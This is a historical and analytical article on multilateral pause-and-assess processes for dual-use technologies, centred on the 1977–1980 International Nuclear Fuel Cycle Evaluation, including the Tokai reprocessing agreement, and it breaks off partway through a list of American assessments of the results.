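# Multilateral pause-and-assess processes before the release of dual-use technologies

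## What a pause-and-assess process is

In a pause-and-assess process, several states or other actors defer some use of a technology while they jointly study the options. The deferred use is usually commercial, such as a sale, an export or the opening of a plant. The standard example is the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), in which governments studied from 1977 to 1980 how to spread nuclear power without spreading nuclear weapons.

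The process has five parts. It begins with a trigger, an event or finding that persuades people to stop and look. The deferral follows. During it, an assessment body of experts or officials whom the participants appoint together carries out the joint study. The participants also need a way to decide what to do with the findings. They might vote, proceed by consensus (adopting a text when nobody formally objects), or leave each government to draw its own conclusions. Last, they need an exit rule, which sets the date or condition on which the deferral ends and what applies if they have agreed on nothing by then.

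Legal scholars have written mostly about the deferral, which they call a moratorium. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity, somewhere between consent and full prohibition. Afterwards the activity may resume freely, resume under limits, or stop for good. Whoever sets up a moratorium has to specify which activities it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds, and how it ends. It can end after a set time, after an outside event such as a given rise in global temperature, through a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, or through some combination of these.

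Herzog and Parson treat a moratorium as separate from any study conducted during it, since people can suspend an activity without examining anything. In a pause-and-assess process, the study is the reason for the pause. The process is therefore closest to the risk-management moratorium, which people adopt to gain time to assess a danger. This is one of three types that Herzog and Parson drew from twelve historical cases. The other two are used as markers in conflicts of principle and as bargaining aids.

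These purposes are easy to confuse because people calling for the same pause may have different ones. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* is about proposals to hold off on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Some supporters of a pause may want to prevent the technique forever, others to get good rules in place first, and others to protect research from controversy. The first group would want a pause that is very hard to lift, while the last would accept a short fixed term. Disagreements over the rule for ending a pause therefore often reflect disagreements about its purpose.

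### Why the time before release matters

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful, usually military, uses. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, makes reactor fuel at low levels and bomb material at high ones. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, also yields material that can be used for either purpose. A government that forbids such work gives up a source of energy, but one that sells the equipment freely may help a customer build a bomb. Some chemicals also have both peaceful and harmful uses. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that states in the Chemical Weapons Convention may still use otherwise forbidden substances for limited purposes such as medicine and research.

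Limits on a technology are least disruptive before anyone has sold it. Once a company has built a plant, it has loans to repay and a workforce to keep. Exported equipment is beyond the seller's control, and users arrange their lives and businesses around what they have bought. Parson, a law professor, writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared. By the time regulators act, some firms and voters have a stake in keeping the technology in use.

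David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In the central passage, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that while people can still control a technology, they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but no one could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the harms, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

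Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasts was futile. He advised people to keep their options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Deferral is one way to keep options open. Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without forecasting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had ruled out. He also doubted that people usually know so little about a new technology. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but people could predict far more about it than anyone could about the car of 1908.

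A pause-and-assess process only makes sense if Croy is right about this, because waiting is useful only when people don't yet know the answer and can learn something about it before release. Parson's account suggests that technologies differ a good deal in how predictable their harms are. Many new machines do harm through emissions and wastes whose behaviour scientists already understand, so regulators can predict those harms. Prediction is harder when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when a single name covers many loosely related techniques. Parson's examples of such groupings include synthetic biology, climate engineering and artificial intelligence. Much of the useful knowledge about technologies like these comes only from use, so a pause before release may delay the evidence as well as the harm.

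Late control can sometimes work. Parson again uses the example of cars, which people began to clean up only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. He adds that this approach works only if the environment doesn't collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage. Know-how is harder to reverse than smog, since no one can make a country forget how to separate plutonium once it has learned.

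### How it differs from its neighbours

A ban has no planned end. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an example from Wasil and colleagues, prohibits member states from making or stockpiling chemical weapons, and no study is due on whether they may resume. A licensing system permits use case by case for applicants who meet standing conditions, whereas a deferral stops a whole class of uses at once. An export control restricts who may buy, and it can run for decades without any study. Governments coordinate these controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

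A pause by a single country or company binds no one else, and that country or company can lift it alone. In 1977, for example, the United States indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing and the recycling of plutonium (NonPro Archive, *Pages 7-8 from FCO 66928*, 2023), though it also proposed a joint evaluation.

Unlike a pause-and-assess process, a treaty negotiation with a standstill freezes the situation while governments bargain rather than while experts investigate. Herzog and Parson describe one from 1948, when Chile proposed that countries freeze their rival claims to Antarctica, and their objections to one another's claims, for five to ten years. According to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, the founders of INFCE agreed that it would be a technical and analytical study, not a negotiation.

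Of these distinctions, the one between a pause and a ban is the least clear in practice. In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Convention paused commercial whaling until a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks, and Just Security describes the result as a de facto ban. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering and could not tell whether one of them was a pause or a ban, because its conditions for ending were so strict or so unclear.

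### Three hard cases

The first hard case is recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Before Paul Berg published his 1972 paper on the technique, a colleague warned him that tumour genes from a virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg put off inserting such genes into the bacterium. By the summer of 1973, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, other researchers had put antibiotic resistance genes into *E. coli*, where the genes still worked, and worried scientists took the matter to the US National Academy of Sciences.

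In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first was making new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to produce toxins. The second was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. For experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the signatories asked only for careful thought. They wanted the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most such work, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the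 hazards, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that worthwhile experiments would suffer.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the hold. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. After four days they concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The NIH issued these guidelines in July 1976. They set a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each kind of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and a shower on the way out. The middle level of biological containment required a strain of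 *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed various laws in the 1970s, but none passed.

Asilomar had a trigger, a deferral, a study of sorts and a decision. Its exit rule was incomplete because the letter gave a condition but no date, and no fallback if the meeting ended without agreement. A multilateral process before commercial release also needs states as participants and a product to hold back, whereas at Asilomar scientists held back research.

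That last difference probably accounts for much of its success. Parson notes that public funders can attach conditions to research grants, and that researchers form small, close networks in which they can debate a risk fully. A company with a finished product to sell works under different conditions. It is also hard to say how good the assessment was, because the absence of a catastrophe after the work resumed could, as Parson allows, reflect either sound judgement or luck.

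The second hard case is a scientific panel that reports while nobody defers anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, like some newer panels on AI, has a joint study and a procedure for agreeing on its text, but no deferral for an exit rule to end. Greenhouse-gas emissions, as Herzog and Parson note, kept rising through two decades of climate negotiations. A government can put such a report aside with little immediate effect, since no sale or licence is waiting on it. INFCE was close to this kind of panel, because its founding communiqué, which the European Commission (1980) quoted, included a promise not to jeopardise the participants' own fuel cycle policies.

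A company that delays its own product, as AI developers have done, has the opposite gap. The delay has a trigger, defers the release, and may well include a study. But the study is not joint, the company decides alone, and it writes any exit rule and can change it. Its competitors remain free to sell. Just Security raises the same concern about a pause among governments, which could end up restraining only the states already inclined to be careful.

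### Legally binding outcomes and political commitments

When a study ends, governments may turn its conclusions into legally binding rules or political commitments. A legally binding rule is a treaty, or a decision under one, that states have a legal duty to follow. A political commitment is a promise by governments, such as a guideline among supplier countries or a summit statement, that creates no legal duty. Other states have a legal claim against a state that breaks a treaty, but they can respond to a broken political commitment only by complaining or by retaliating in ways that were already open to them.

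Telling the two apart can take some care, and the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is still drafting guidance on it. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) proposed six draft conclusions. According to the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), these included one on legal bindingness and one on whether the parties have expressly indicated their intent. On 5 June 2026, the chair of the Commission's drafting committee reported that it had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions (Fife, 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*).

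The popular name for a pause doesn't reliably show whether it is legally binding. The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which many people call a moratorium on climate engineering, is a non-binding invitation to governments to consider some guidance, with an exception for certain small-scale research, according to Just Security. The whaling pause was an amendment under a treaty, so it legally bound members that had not formally objected.

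A rule's legal force alone does not determine whether people follow it. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no formal inspection process. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were not law, but the agency could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them.

The deferral can also differ in legal force from the study's results. In the Antarctic Treaty, governments made the deferral binding by barring new territorial claims while the treaty is in force. According to Skjoldebrand, the participants in INFCE agreed at the outset that its results would not commit them, so its final reports were not legally or politically binding.

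## How the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation was set up and run, 1976–1980

INFCE grew out of an American effort to stop the trade in plants that separate plutonium. The governments that joined agreed to study the problem together but never agreed on a common pause. Separate deferrals ran alongside the study. The United States put off commercial reprocessing at home, Japan put off one use of plutonium, and France and West Germany promised not to export more of the most sensitive plants.

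### Why governments wanted plutonium

A power reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. Nobody can make a weapon from the plutonium while it is still in the used fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Once a reprocessing plant separates it, the owner can use it in new fuel or in a bomb. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976), President Gerald Ford called this double use "the root of the problem".

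In early 1977, an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat that plutonium from ordinary power stations could be used in weapons, though many people believed it was unfit for them (The Japan Times, *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977*, 2013). If so, any civilian reprocessing plant brought its owner closer to a bomb, whatever its intended purpose.

Most power reactors of the time were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as their coolant. They can burn plutonium mixed with uranium, which saves some fresh uranium. Using plutonium in fast breeder reactors could save much more. A breeder converts the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly waste, into more plutonium than it uses up. A country with breeders could in principle get dozens of times more energy from each tonne of uranium, but only if a reprocessing plant kept recovering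 the plutonium.

Governments without much fuel of their own took this seriously. Japan relied heavily on imported oil, and the Arab embargo of 1973 had shown its leaders how exposed they were. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called his country's dispute with Washington over reprocessing a "life or death" issue, according to Costello's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2003), a study based on declassified American papers. The European Community's policy was to preserve the choice of recycling plutonium in both ordinary and fast reactors, which meant reprocessing used fuel, according to the European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980).

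The United States had plenty of coal and uranium, so it stood to lose much less by waiting than energy-poor countries did. According to a contemporary account in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, those countries felt that only the United States was in a position to put the danger of nuclear weapons spreading ahead of energy supply.

### India's test and the plant sales

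In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. Martinez (2002), in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*, argues that the test showed what a country could do once it knew how to extract plutonium from used fuel. The test turned the spread of nuclear weapons from a marginal concern of American foreign policy into a nearly central one.

Exporters were preparing to sell that capability. France had contracts for reprocessing plants with Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany had one with Brazil. American pressure ended the South Korean deal. The other two were still in place when Resources reviewed the events of 1977, but France withdrew from the Pakistani deal in 1978. European companies suspected that Washington's real aim was to protect American dominance in light-water reactor sales.

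The main supplier countries had been meeting in London since April 1975, at American initiative. They agreed on a longer list of controlled items and on uniform safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. But these safeguards covered only what a supplier exported from then on, not the buyer's other nuclear material and facilities. The customers resented having no part in writing the rules, and INFCE was partly a response to that complaint.

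The United States couldn't have settled the matter alone. President Ford acknowledged in 1976 that it now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, and that no single country could control the spread of reprocessing.

### Ford's call for three years of restraint

On 28 October 1976 President Ford announced that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as an inevitable step in nuclear power. It would delay commercial reprocessing until it had resolved the uncertainties, and would then proceed only if reprocessing proved consistent with its international aims. He also called on all nations not to export, or promise to export, reprocessing and enrichment technology or facilities for at least three years. During that time, suppliers and customers could assess "the wisdom of plutonium use" and find safer ways to meet their needs.

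He offered binding letters of intent for American reactor fuel to countries that accepted limits, and in some cases the United States would exchange fresh fuel for their used fuel. He also ordered the federal Energy Research and Development Administration to plan an evaluation of reprocessing, and told the State Department to invite other countries to help design and carry it out.

Ford's plan therefore already combined a deferral with a study. However, the United States would have run the study and invited other countries to take part, and the deferral had a minimum length but no end date. Ford also didn't propose a procedure for suppliers and customers to decide together whether to end the deferral.

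Officials had argued over whether he should ask for the three years in public. According to memos in the White House's *Statement on Nuclear Policy* file, the State Department opposed a clear public call. It thought France would be more willing to hold back in practice if Washington didn't press it publicly. It also expected customer countries to complain that the United States was denying them technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty seemed to promise. Under that 1968 treaty, countries without nuclear weapons give up the right to acquire them and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

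David Elliott, of the National Security Council staff, replied that newspapers had already reported the plan, so dropping it would look like a retreat. He thought Ford could tell the customers that the pause was temporary, while experts determined whether inspectors could safeguard reprocessing at all. He added that no customer would need a reprocessing plant for at least ten years. The draft Elliott circulated with his memo included only a call for "maximum restraint", and Ford issued a version that added the three years.

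Elliott's point about the ten years is the best argument for the timing, since a customer with no use for a plant until the late 1980s would lose little by waiting until 1979. The argument is weaker for a government that wanted the plant as insurance against a future cut-off, or one that had already signed a contract.

The State Department had sounded out France, Britain, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union beforehand. Their replies were guarded, but the White House staff expected them not to object. The same file contains a draft answer for Ford's coming debate with Jimmy Carter, his Democratic opponent, in which Ford was to say that asking other nations to follow the American lead before negotiating a basis for it would be counterproductive. He then made his appeal without an agreement.

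The election helps to explain the hurry. Carter had made the spread of nuclear weapons a campaign issue since a speech at the United Nations in May, and Ford's staff worried that if Ford said nothing, he would seem to have given in to the nuclear industry. According to the American broadcaster PBS, Ford gave the statement as a campaign speech in Ohio five days before the election, which he lost. His energy agency had not fully accepted the new policy. Martinez quotes a *Los Angeles Times* editorial complaining that the agency had persuaded White House budget officials to back $12 million for purposes at odds with the statement.

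### Carter's indefinite deferral

Carter went further within three months of taking office. His *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), issued on 7 April, said the United States would defer commercial reprocessing and plutonium recycling indefinitely because its own experience had shown that nuclear power could do without them. A partly built private reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, would get no federal money or encouragement. Carter also postponed commercial breeder reactors and moved research money to fuel cycles that gave no direct access to weapons material. The embargo on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology would continue.

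The international study came last on his list, and he promised only to "explore" it. It would look for alternative fuel cycles and for ways to guarantee countries that shared American aims a supply of fuel and storage for used fuel. The US government sent other governments a note asking for comments and suggestions, according to the NonPro Archive.

Neither the deferral nor the embargo depended on what the study found. Carter had decided about American reprocessing before he proposed that other countries examine the question with him, and he hoped they would follow his example. Governments he invited could reasonably wonder whether he wanted an open inquiry or an endorsement. But the United States would have had little credibility asking others to forgo plutonium if it had opened the Barnwell reprocessing plant.

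Historians and contemporaries have read the change of course differently. Martinez writes that Carter abandoned his predecessors' discreet coalition-building for a loud, principled stand. Resources describes nearly the reverse, in which the new administration began 1977 by pressing suppliers and customers, was rebuffed, and turned by April to cooperation and incentives. Both accounts fit part of the record. Carter made his case in public and kept the export embargo. But the evaluation was a concession to countries that had refused to take instructions, and it let customers take part, which the London suppliers had not.

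Leaders of the main Western economies accepted the proposal "in principle" at their summit in London on 7 and 8 May 1977, when one of their governments was already in an open dispute with the United States.

### The Tokai agreement

Japan had nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, at a cost of more than $200 million. The plant was to handle fuel from the United States, and under the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement Japan could not reprocess that fuel without a joint decision. Carter's policy could therefore have left the plant idle.

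Costello recounts that in early 1977 Vice President Walter Mondale told Fukuda that reprocessing facilities of this kind were "simply bomb factories". Fukuda sent a special representative, Ryukichi Imai, to argue Japan's case in Washington. Imai proposed limiting reprocessing to the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Japan, the four countries whose nuclear programmes he thought could justify a full fuel cycle. He said that Japan had accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for peaceful technology and had developed its programme with American guidance, so a sudden reversal would breed distrust.

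Japanese officials also complained, with reason, of unequal treatment. Long-standing agreements gave the United States no control over the reprocessing of American fuel in Western Europe, so it could press Japan in a way it couldn't press France or West Germany.

American officials first looked for a technical way out. They asked whether Tokai could run on a modified process, called coprocessing, in which plutonium comes out mixed with uranium and never appears in pure form. By late August they had given up insisting on it from the start. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance* contains the terms that Carter then told his negotiator to seek:

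- Japan would agree publicly that recycling plutonium in light-water reactors was premature, and would actively support INFCE.
- Tokai would separate only as much plutonium as Japan needed to develop advanced reactors.
- Japan would put off any major move towards a second plant, of 1,500 tons, while INFCE lasted.
- Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body that applies nuclear safeguards, would have the fullest access, including continuous inspection.

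In return Tokai could start up as designed, with a limited amount of fuel, and Japan would carry out a major coprocessing experiment afterwards.

Japan asked to put off the decision on coprocessing for two years, until it had the results of further research and of INFCE. It accepted that it couldn't use American fuel after those two years unless it then adopted coprocessing. It also offered to delay building a plant, to which it had already committed money, that would convert the plutonium for use in fuel. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, set out this offer in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* and recommended accepting it. Jessica Tuchman, another adviser, objected that Congress would see it as too generous and wanted a firm promise of coprocessing unless both sides found it unworkable, but Carter wrote "ok" at the bottom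 of Brzezinski's memorandum.

The negotiators met in Tokyo from 29 August to 1 September, according to the official record, *Japan-United States* (1977). On 12 September the two governments announced that they would defer decisions on the commercial use of plutonium in light-water reactors "at least during" INFCE, which they expected to take two years. Tokai was allowed to process up to 99 tons of used fuel, and Japan would store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into fuel, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The limit was less than half the plant's annual design capacity of 210 tonnes.

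Japan could thus open its plant and separate plutonium, which it had most wanted to do. It deferred a commercial use that it wasn't ready for anyway, and its breeder research continued. But this was the only deferral that governments tied to the evaluation by date. If the arrangement lapsed without a new joint decision, Japan would have no right to reprocess American fuel at Tokai, so delay put more pressure on Japan than on the United States.

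### What Western Europe went on building

Washington had no such hold over the European programmes, which continued. France was building a full-sized breeder, Superphénix, and West Germany was building a smaller one at Kalkar. In 1978 the British parliament approved a new plant at Windscale to reprocess light-water fuel. The British were already reprocessing fuel there from an older type of reactor. During the talks over Tokai, American arms control officials pointed out that Japan could send fuel from its British-supplied reactor to Britain, since the United States had no say over that fuel.

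Japan also sent fuel of American origin abroad for reprocessing. In August 1979 Japan's science minister, Kaneko, thanked American officials for twice approving such transfers, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1979). The limits at Tokai therefore slowed reprocessing inside Japan more than the reprocessing of Japanese fuel overall.

France and West Germany agreed to restrain future exports of reprocessing and enrichment plants, but when INFCE began they had not given up their contracts with Pakistan and Brazil.

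These positions shaped INFCE's founding communiqué, which the European Commission quotes at length. In it, the participants promised to respect each country's choices and not to jeopardise national fuel cycle policies or "international cooperation, agreements and contracts" for peaceful nuclear energy, so long as agreed safeguards applied. On its face, that wording protected both the breeder programmes and the disputed sales. Joining INFCE therefore did not oblige any participant to stop anything, but governments with billions invested would probably not have joined on other terms.

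### The Washington conference and the working groups

Forty countries and four international organisations attended the organising conference in Washington from 19 to 21 October 1977, according to the IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980). A week later the United States sent the communiqué to the United Nations (*Note verbale dated 27 October 1977*).

The conference divided the work among eight groups. Countries volunteered to chair them, and every group had two or three co-chairs.

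| Group | Subject | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Availability of nuclear fuel and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2 | Availability of enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3 | Assurances of long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4 | Reprocessing, plutonium handling and recycling | Japan, United Kingdom |
| 5 | Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6 | Management of used fuel | Argentina, Spain |
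| 7 | Waste management and disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8 | Advanced fuel cycles and reactor concepts | South Korea, Romania, United States |

The chairs came from both supplier and customer countries, and from both rich and poorer ones. India, whose test had helped prompt the evaluation, co-chaired the first group. The choice of chairs also let countries with an interest in each technology largely direct its study. Japan and Britain, which both ran reprocessing plants, led the group on reprocessing. The United States, which hoped to find alternatives to plutonium, helped lead the group studying them.

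That arrangement had an advantage, because these countries had the engineers and the operating data. But the United States had to make any case against reprocessing to a group whose chairs had already decided to reprocess. Other participants could partly balance the chairs, since the communiqué let every country and organisation contribute to any group on an equal footing.

The 22 co-chairs, and no one else, made up the Technical Co-ordinating Committee, which kept the groups' work consistent and wrote the overall summary. At its first meeting they elected Abram Chayes, a professor in the American delegation who had presided over the Washington conference, as temporary chairman, and they reconfirmed him from one meeting to the next. Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contribution, doesn't explain why Chayes never became permanent chairman. Because the post was formally temporary,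 the committee could replace its American chairman at any meeting.

The IAEA supported the study with its board's authorisation but didn't direct it. It organised the meetings and served as the secretariat of the committee and the plenary conferences. It also supplied scientific secretaries or rapporteurs to six of the eight groups, contributed its own expertise, and later published the reports. Participants could therefore use an established organisation's staff without placing the study under its governing board.

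By the end, 66 countries and five international organisations had joined. The European Commission's printed list includes Pakistan, Brazil and South Korea, the three buyers in the disputed sales, as well as Israel, South Africa, Iraq and the Soviet Union, but not China. The membership was far broader than that of the London suppliers' group, and it included several countries that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France among them. Governments could join easily because they took on no obligation by doing so.

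Sources differ on the size of the effort. Skjoldebrand gives 134 working-group meetings between 1977 and 1979, plus nine of the co-ordinating committee and two plenary conferences. According to the abstract of *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy*, a 1980 article in *Energy Policy*, the eight working groups held 61 meetings with 519 experts from 46 countries and five international organisations. The meeting counts may differ because only one includes sub-group sessions. The number of countries may be below 66 because some countries never sent an expert to a working group.

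Skjoldebrand thought the number of experts was very hard to estimate, though the IAEA's mailing list for working papers had 700 names. The agency reproduced about 25,000 pages of report material. The finished work had eight volumes from the groups and a ninth with the summary.

### Reports without dissent

INFCE was a non-binding study, so its groups made no policy recommendations. Their reports would go to governments, which could consider them when setting their own nuclear policies and when discussing trade and safeguards with one another.

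All eight groups delivered their reports without separate or dissenting views. In their closing communiqué, which Skjoldebrand reproduces, the participants welcomed this but conceded that not every group member agreed with all of the wording. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the American delegate Gerard Smith told the final conference not to assume that his country, or any other, accepted everything the groups had written. His government still believed that it could prudently put off committing to an economy based on plutonium.

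Governments can accept a disputed sentence much more easily when it doesn't commit them to anything. This probably helped 66 countries finish without a minority report, but it also makes their unanimity weak evidence of what they would do afterwards. Readers couldn't tell from the reports where the experts had agreed and where they had settled for wording each side could accept.

The United States, which sponsored the study, had modest hopes for it. Smith told Kaneko in August 1979 that he expected useful technical guidelines but no great breakthrough in thinking, and that governments would need further international arrangements once the study was over. Congress had passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978 without waiting for the results, and Kaneko remarked that the American criteria for transferring Japanese fuel had since become stricter.

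### The end of the study and of the limits at Tokai

The first plenary conference met in November 1978, and the final one met in Vienna from 25 to 27 February 1980. There, the delegates received the reports, sent them to governments, released them to the public and dissolved the working groups. They created no successor body and set no deadline for governments to respond.

The evaluation took 28 months instead of the two years that the United States and Japan had allowed in their Tokai agreement. By August 1979 the two governments had agreed in principle to extend the agreement until about April 1980. The State Department had to lay the extension before Congress for 15 legislative days, and running Tokai after April would require another joint decision. Kaneko asked the Americans to consider Japan's coprocessing research, the outcome of INFCE, and Japan's need for energy when making that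 decision.

Japan and the United States had already had to clarify what Japan's promise to hold back a second plant covered. Japan had changed its rules so that private companies could build one, and Kaneko asked whether the Americans regarded this as the "major move" that Japan had agreed to avoid. Smith and his colleagues said they did not. Nobody had started construction, but companies could now prepare for it during the deferral.

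The limit on Tokai's output outlasted INFCE by more than a year. In October 1981 the two governments allowed the plant to reprocess American fuel up to its full design capacity while they worked out a long-term arrangement, according to the *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). They set a deadline of 31 December 1984 for that arrangement.

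## What the fuel cycle evaluation found and what governments did next

INFCE's experts expected nuclear power to grow very fast, and much of what they concluded about plutonium depended on that forecast. They thought recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money, while using it in breeders might save a lot. They also concluded that better technology could do little to stop a government that wanted a bomb. The US government and its critics could both find support for their existing policies in the reports.

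### The growth forecast

The experts based their forecast on estimates by IAEA member countries and on studies by two organisations of industrialised states, the Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Energy Agency. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memo to the NRC commissioners, compared this forecast with a lower one that the US Department of Energy had made in July 1979. Both forecasts cover the world outside the communist countries and give electrical capacity in gigawatts. A large reactor provides about one gigawatt.

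| Year | INFCE | US Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 245–274 | 216–247 |
| 1990 | 373–462 | 305–376 |
| 1995 | 550–770 | 418–552 |
| 2000 | 850–1,200 | 550–750 |

At the end of 2000 the world had roughly 350 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, including Russia, eastern Europe and China, which neither forecast covered. INFCE's lowest forecast was more than twice that. The Energy Department's was closer but still at least 200 gigawatts too high.

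Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Smith, the American delegate to INFCE, advised President Carter nine days before INFCE's final conference that the growth projections were "outdated and much too high" (*Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond*, 1980). During 1980 the industrialised countries' projections fell 30 per cent below those they had given INFCE the year before, according to the IAEA. The agency thought this a paradox because oil had risen by 24 per cent in a year, to $34 a barrel, and leaders of countries with little fuel of their own still called nuclear power vital, yet they could not revive their programmes.

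Part of the error probably arose because INFCE relied on national estimates. A government that had announced a large building programme had little reason to admit doubts about it in an international study.

The growth forecast mattered because it determined how soon uranium was expected to run short. On INFCE's figures, reactors would need between 117,000 and 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide a year by 2000, depending on their number and type. Mines could produce about 50,700 short tons in 1978. In the best conditions, they might reach 143,000 to 156,000 a year in the 1990s, before output from known deposits fell to 26,000 by 2025. At the top of the demand range, reactors would need more uranium before the end of the century than mines could supply even at their peak. Breeders would relieve such a shortage, so an inflated growth forecast exaggerated the case for building them. Even so,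 the experts thought that with enough exploration the industry could meet demand until 2000 without undue difficulty.

### What plutonium was worth

The experts' view of light-water reactors was close to the American view. They thought the profitability of reprocessing depended on the price of uranium and on what the owner did with the plutonium, and that recycling plutonium in light-water reactors was unlikely to save much money. Some governments favoured recycling anyway, for energy security.

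The experts concluded that breeders could bring considerable savings if engineers cut the cost of building and fuelling them far enough. They had little evidence, since France was still building its first full-sized breeder. According to Vance and Smith, the participants agreed that breeders made little sense for countries with small electricity grids and limited nuclear experience. That conclusion was useful to the US government, which worried most about new countries acquiring plutonium.

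The experts also cast doubt on many governments' belief that they had to reprocess used fuel before they could dispose of the waste. INFCE's groups found that owners could store used fuel safely for long periods and that burying it without reprocessing looked realistic. They compared the waste from seven fuel cycles and concluded that the differences in health and environmental effects were too small to be the basis for choosing among them.

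### Why technical fixes were not enough

The experts considered about ten technical measures in their search for the safer fuel cycles that Carter wanted. One was coprocessing, which the United States had first sought at Tokai. Others were putting the reprocessing and fuel plants on one site and "spiking" fresh fuel with intensely radioactive material to make it dangerous to handle. The experts judged that such measures would greatly reduce the risk of theft but would have only a limited effect on the spread of weapons to more countries. The measures would hinder a thief, who has to carry the plutonium away and purify it in secret, more than a government, which already owns the plant and employs the chemists.

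Thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into a usable form of uranium, offered little net advantage, and INFCE's groups didn't expect commercial thorium reactors before 2000. They considered safeguards more important than technical changes, and thought institutional measures might be as well. These measures included plants owned by several countries, international stores for plutonium and used fuel, and a fuel bank. The bank would hold uranium for customers who had kept their non-proliferation promises but whose suppliers had broken a contract.

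All of these arrangements needed agreement among governments, so after more than two years the engineers had in effect returned the question to the diplomats without giving them a text to negotiate from.

The experts were least convincing when they compared the risks of different fuel cycles. They called plutonium from power stations an unattractive route to a weapon compared with plutonium made for the purpose. But Hanrahan noted that no other nuclear-weapon state had challenged the American statement that power-station plutonium would work in a bomb. The working group on breeders concluded that diverting material from a breeder programme would be no easier, in the long term, than diverting it from a programme that never reprocessed. The words "in the long term" matter because the plutonium in used fuel becomes easier to extract as the fuel loses radioactivity over the decades, whereas a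 breeder programme separates plutonium from the start.

### How each side read the reports

American officials had begun counting wins and losses before the study ended. The *INFCE Status Report*, an American assessment from November 1979, sets out what its writer called the conventional view among the US officials working on INFCE. They counted four gains:

- the other participants accepted that recycling in ordinary reactors had only marginal economic value;
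- the reports played down poorer countries' need for reprocessing and breeders;
- countries could dispose of used fuel without reprocessing it;
- research reactors could use less highly enriched fuel.

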